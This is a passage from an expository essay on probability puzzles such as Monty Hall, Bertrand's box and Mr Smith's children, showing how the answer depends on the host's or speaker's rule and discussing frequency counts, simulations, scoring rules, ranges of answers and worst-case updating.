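The same disguised story can then appear in several versions that differ only in the host's rule. If the rule changes from the standard host to the random host, a method that follows the story should change its labels for claims 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 and keep the other three. If the rule changes to the door-3 host instead, the labels for claims 4, 5, 6 and 7 should change. Claims 2, 3 and 4 mostly test whether the model has understood the rule, while the others require it to work out what follows from the rule. A method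 that relies on memory would give the same labels for every version.

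## Information that settles which answer is right

Rachel believes Monty Hall is a random host and Stephen believes he is a standard one. Comparing their answers won't show which of them is right, because they disagree about how the host chooses a door. The most direct evidence would be a statement of his rule. Without it, they can count how often he opens each door or check where the car is. If they can't do any of this, they can still work out the range of possible answers.

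### Asking about the other cases

Sometimes the text gives the rule, as in the card game at Duke University, where the experimenter announced beforehand what he would do. If it doesn't, a solver can ask the speaker what he would have said in the other cases. Suppose Mr Smith says that at least one of his two children is a boy, and that he would certainly have said so if both were boys. The solver then asks what he would have said if he had one boy and one girl.

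| Mr Smith's reply | Probability of the report with one of each | Probability of two boys |
|---|---|---|
| "I would have mentioned the boy." | 1 | 1/3 |
| "I would have mentioned either one, at random." | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "I would have mentioned the girl." | 0 | 1 |

The solver also needs to ask what a father of two boys would have said, because the bragging father Khovanova imagines would not have said only "at least one" if he had two.

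According to de Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, Glenn Shafer showed in 1985 that correct updating requires knowing this rule, but he also remarked that practical problems don't always come with one. A list of the possible reports is enough when they don't overlap, as when the school principal asked families with boys to leave the room. De Cooman and Zaffalon prove, much as Grünwald and Halpern do, that someone who knows nothing more about the process is not justified in striking out possibilities after a report that overlaps with another.

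### Counting the doors

When the contestant has picked door 1, a host who always shows a goat opens door 3 with probability (1 + q)/3, where q is the probability that he opens door 3 if the car is behind door 1. If f is the share of these games in which he opens door 3, then q = 3f − 1, and switching after he opens door 3 wins with probability 1/(1 + q) = 1/(3f). An observer can therefore work out the chance that switching wins from how often the host opens door 3, without seeing where the car is.

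Gill describes a situation, adapted from Morgan and colleagues, in which this could happen. A contestant has inside information that the show hides the car at random every week, but Monty chooses between two goats on the spur of the moment. She doesn't know his habits, but she could learn them from old episodes.

The table gives the expected results of 300 games in which the contestant picks door 1.

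| Host | Goat behind door 2 | Goat behind door 3 | Car exposed | Switching wins after a goat behind door 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard host | 150 | 150 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Door-3 host | 100 | 200 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Random host | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1/2 |

In about 19 out of 20 series of 300 games, a standard host would open door 3 between 133 and 167 times, so 300 games are plenty to distinguish him from the door-3 host. Over a long series, the host's bias doesn't affect how many cars a switching contestant wins, and in that respect Coutinho and colleagues are right that it becomes irrelevant. But a long series is also the best way to measure the bias.

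An observer can identify the random host sooner, because he has only a 1.7 per cent chance of getting through ten games without exposing the car. The observer can also use the same record to identify a host who exposes it less often. If the host always opens door 2 or door 3, he exposes a car behind door 2 with probability (1 − r)/3, where r is the probability that he shows a goat behind door 3 when the car is behind door 2. The observer can work out r from how often this happens, and then find q from how often the host shows a goat behind door 3, which has probability (q + r)/3.

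Now suppose the archive omits every episode in which the host revealed the car. The random host's 300 games shrink to 200, with a goat revealed behind door 2 in half and behind door 3 in the other half. The standard host's record has the same proportions. An observer who applied the formula 1/(3f) to the random host's remaining games would get 2/3, but the right answer is 1/2. The formula assumes that the car is behind door 1 in a third of the games. The car was behind door 2 or door 3 in all the omitted games, so it is behind door 1 in half of those that remain.

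The observer also needs to know the starting probabilities. If the car were behind door 1 with probability 1/3, door 2 with probability 1/2 and door 3 with probability 1/6, a standard host would open door 3 in two thirds of games, just like the door-3 host. Switching after door 3 was opened would then win with probability (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4, compared with 1/2 for the door-3 host.

The count also works for fathers. If a father with two boys always says "at least one is a boy", and a share f of all fathers of two say it, then a father who says it has two boys with probability 1/(4f). That probability is 1/2 if half of all fathers of two say it, and 1/3 if three quarters do.

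### Looking behind the doors

Someone who can see where the car was doesn't need starting probabilities. She can count how often the car was behind door 2 in games where the contestant picked door 1 and the host showed a goat behind door 3. With a standard host, the proportion settles near 2/3.

Rachel would lose money in those games if she bet on her answer. She gives door 1 a probability of 1/2, so she thinks $3 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $6 if the car is there. With a standard host, she gains $3 one time in three and loses $3 the other two times, so her average result is

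1/3 × $3 − 2/3 × $3 = −$1.

The solver who gave Bertrand's mixed box a probability of 1/3 before the drawer opened and 1/2 afterwards also lost $1, but she lost it every time. Rachel will win a third of her bets on average, so she still has about an 8 per cent chance of being ahead after ten bets, and about one chance in 5,000 after 100. The trader who took the solver's money only had to know her prices, but anyone who wants to profit from Rachel has to be right about the host. If he opened one of the other two doors at random, the same bets would break even on average.

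Forecasters can keep score without betting. The Brier loss adds up the squared errors of the probabilities a forecaster gives to the possible outcomes, so a lower score is better. Rachel's forecast of 1/2 for each closed door scores 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 wherever the car is. Stephen gives 1/3 to door 1 and 2/3 to door 2, so he scores 2/9 if the car is behind door 2 and 8/9 if it is behind door 1. With a standard host, his average is

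2/3 × 2/9 + 1/3 × 8/9 = 4/9,

which beats Rachel's 1/2. With a random host who has shown a goat, the two outcomes are equally likely and his average is 5/9, so Rachel does better.

Gill notes that contestants on the real show almost never switched, and that apparently nobody kept a tally of earlier contestants' results. Each contestant played the final round only once, so they could not learn from experience. Pigeons in a 2010 study by Herbranson and Schroeder, which Gill cites, became very good at winning a version of the game by trying both choices and seeing what happened. But a bird that learns to switch has learned only that switching wins more often than staying, which is also true with a door-3 host over many games.

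### Why a simulation can't choose the host

A simulation also produces a long record of outcomes, but the programmer has already decided how the host behaves. If her program makes the host avoid the car and choose at random between two goats, switching after he opens door 3 wins about two thirds of the time. If it makes him open a door at random and discards the games in which he reveals the car, switching wins about half the time. Rachel and Stephen could each write one of these programs, and each would confirm their own answer. The program that simulated ten million families and gave 33.3 per cent for two boys kept every family with at least one boy.

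A simulation can still catch arithmetic mistakes. Someone who accepts the standard rule for the host but answers one half can simulate the game and see that the answer doesn't follow from that rule.

Gürtler and Kaminski (2026), in *noDice*, warn that when a programmer substitutes a fair coin flip for an unknown part of the rule, nothing limits how wrong the result could be. Their example is a plane coming in to land while a vehicle crosses the runway. At each step the vehicle moves forward with a chance of either 50 or 75 per cent, and nobody knows how it chooses between the two. Their program covers every way of choosing and calculates that, after three particular sensor readings, the probability that the vehicle is still on the runway is at most about 3.6 per cent.

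In Monty Hall, the fair coin can even produce an answer of 1/2. Suppose the host always shows a goat and offers a switch when the contestant has picked the car, but nobody knows how often he does so otherwise. If he does it in a fraction t of the other cases, switching after an offer wins with probability 2t/(2t + 1). A programmer who models the host's unknown choice in those cases as a fair coin flip sets t to 1/2 and gets exactly 1/2, although the true probability of winning could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

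### The range of possible answers

When part of the rule is missing, a solver can calculate the answer for every rule that fits what she knows and report the lowest and highest answers instead of guessing. The Monty Hall rows below give the probability that switching wins after the host shows a goat behind door 3.

| Puzzle | What the solver knows about the process | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
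| Monty Hall | The host always shows a goat | 1/2 | 1 |
| Monty Hall | He might expose the car or open no door | 0 | 1 |
| Bertrand's box, second coin gold | The report of gold is certain if both coins are gold | 1/2 | 1 |
| Mr Smith, two boys | The report of a boy is certain if both are boys | 1/3 | 1 |
| Mr Smith, two boys | A father of two boys might say something else | 0 | 1 |

Under the stated conditions, one half is the lowest possible answer to Monty Hall and Bertrand's box. In the Mr Smith problem, it lies between the lowest and highest possible answers. Without those conditions, the solver can learn nothing about the answer from the report alone. For example, if the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1, but opens door 2 and exposes the car when it is behind door 2, then switching never wins after the host reveals a goat behind door 3.

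Not knowing the starting probabilities can also produce a range of answers. Liell-Cock and Staton imagine a family with one human child and one adopted from another planet, where nobody knows the probability that the adopted child is a boy. Given only that at least one child is a boy, the probability that both are boys lies between 0 and 1/2.

De Cooman and Zaffalon base a method of cautious updating on ranges like these. In ordinary betting theory, a person has one fair price for each ticket. They allow her two, the most she would pay and the least she would accept. If she knows only that the host always shows a goat, she would pay up to 50 cents for a $1 ticket on switching after he opens door 3, and would not sell one for less than $1. At prices in between, she neither buys nor sells. They derive the method from a version of coherence that allows for ranges.

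De Cooman and Zaffalon say that one choice is strictly better only if it has a higher expected value under every process that might be operating. Switching fails this test because, with the door-3 host, it is no better than sticking. They therefore conclude that the contestant should remain undecided, but add that she "almost-prefers" switching, because she would switch for any payment, however small. If the host might also have opened no door, she lacks even this weak preference.

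### Preparing for the worst host

A contestant who wants a single number can choose the forecast with the smallest expected loss under the worst possible rule the host could follow. In *Robust Probability Updating*, Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2016) treat this as a game in which the host chooses his rule to make the car's position as hard to predict as possible. They admit that people seldom try to be as uninformative as they can, but offer the game as a way to limit the loss when nobody knows how the information was selected.

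For Monty Hall, they find that the contestant should assign probability 1/3 to her own door and 2/3 to the other closed door, whichever goat she sees. The table compares the average Brier loss of three forecasts. The door-2 host opens door 2 whenever he can.

| Forecast | Door-3 host | Standard host | Door-2 host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 for her own door and 2/3 for the other, after either goat | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
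| 1/2 for each closed door, after either goat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 for each after door 3, certainty of a win by switching after door 2 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

The third forecast is correct and scores best against the door-3 host, but it scores badly against other hosts. Answering one half whichever goat is shown scores worse than the 1/3 and 2/3 forecast against every host who always shows a goat.

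For many scoring rules, van Ommen and colleagues find that under the worst-case reporting process, a state has the same probability after every report consistent with it, a condition they call "reverse CAR". In Monty Hall, the car could be behind the contestant's door whichever other door is opened to show a goat, so that door keeps its starting probability of 1/3. In Bertrand's box, the mixed box stays at 1/3 whether the first coin is gold or silver, so after a gold coin the second is gold with probability 2/3. If Mr Smith must say either "at least one is a boy" or "at least one is a girl", the probability of one of each stays at 1/2, so after "at least one is a boy" the probability of two boys is also 1/2. The solver still has to know which reports are possible, because if Mr Smith's only alternative is "no boys", each family allows only one report and the answer is 1/3.

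These numbers are chosen as a precaution and may be wrong for the actual host, as they are when the door-3 host opens door 3. The forecast can also depend on how it is scored. Van Ommen and colleagues split one of the unchosen doors into two narrow doors, each with probability 1/6, and have the host open either both of these or the other unchosen door. If he opens the narrow doors, the contestant should give her own door probability 1/3 under logarithmic loss but about 0.38 under Brier loss. Logarithmic loss depends only on the probability she gave the true outcome.

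Assuming that the host wants to keep the car doesn't determine his habits either. *The Monty Hall Problem* (2011) proves that a host who hides the car at random can prefer either goat as strongly as he likes and still hold the contestant to a 2/3 chance. The worst case determines q only if the contestant is scored on her probabilities rather than on whether she wins.

### Acting on a wide range

Ranges can be too wide to use. De Cooman and Zaffalon give the example of a disease that affects 1 per cent of people and a test that is always right. A patient's result is missing. If we rule nothing out, the probability that he is healthy stays at 99 per cent. But if only positive results go missing, he is certainly ill, and if only negative ones do, he is certainly well, so the range for that probability runs from 0 to 1. Their remedy is to find out why results go missing, and they add that further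 information can narrow a range but never contradict it. That is good advice, but it doesn't help a doctor who has to decide about treatment before she can find out.

When the host always shows a goat and the car is equally likely to be behind each door, switching never lowers a Monty Hall contestant's chance of winning. A contestant who can't say what that chance is still has a good reason to switch, so de Cooman and Zaffalon's advice to remain undecided seems too cautious here.

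*Dominance in the Monty Hall Problem* (2011) proves a result that needs no starting probabilities. Suppose a contestant plans to pick door 1 and to stick if the host offers her door 2. She could instead pick door 2 and always switch. The new plan loses only if the car is behind door 2. In that case, the host would have offered her door 2 under the old plan, and she would have lost by sticking with door 1. So the new plan wins whenever the old one does, wherever the car is and whichever goat the host prefers to show.

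This also resolves the game in which the car had probabilities of 1/3, 2/15 and 8/15 of being behind doors 1, 2 and 3. A contestant who picked door 1 was right to stick after the standard host opened door 3, but even if she sticks then and switches whenever he opens door 2, she wins only 7/10 of her games. If she picks door 2, the least likely door, and always switches, she wins 13/15.

Both arguments depend on the host always showing a goat and offering the switch, so neither applies if he offers it only to contestants who have picked the car.
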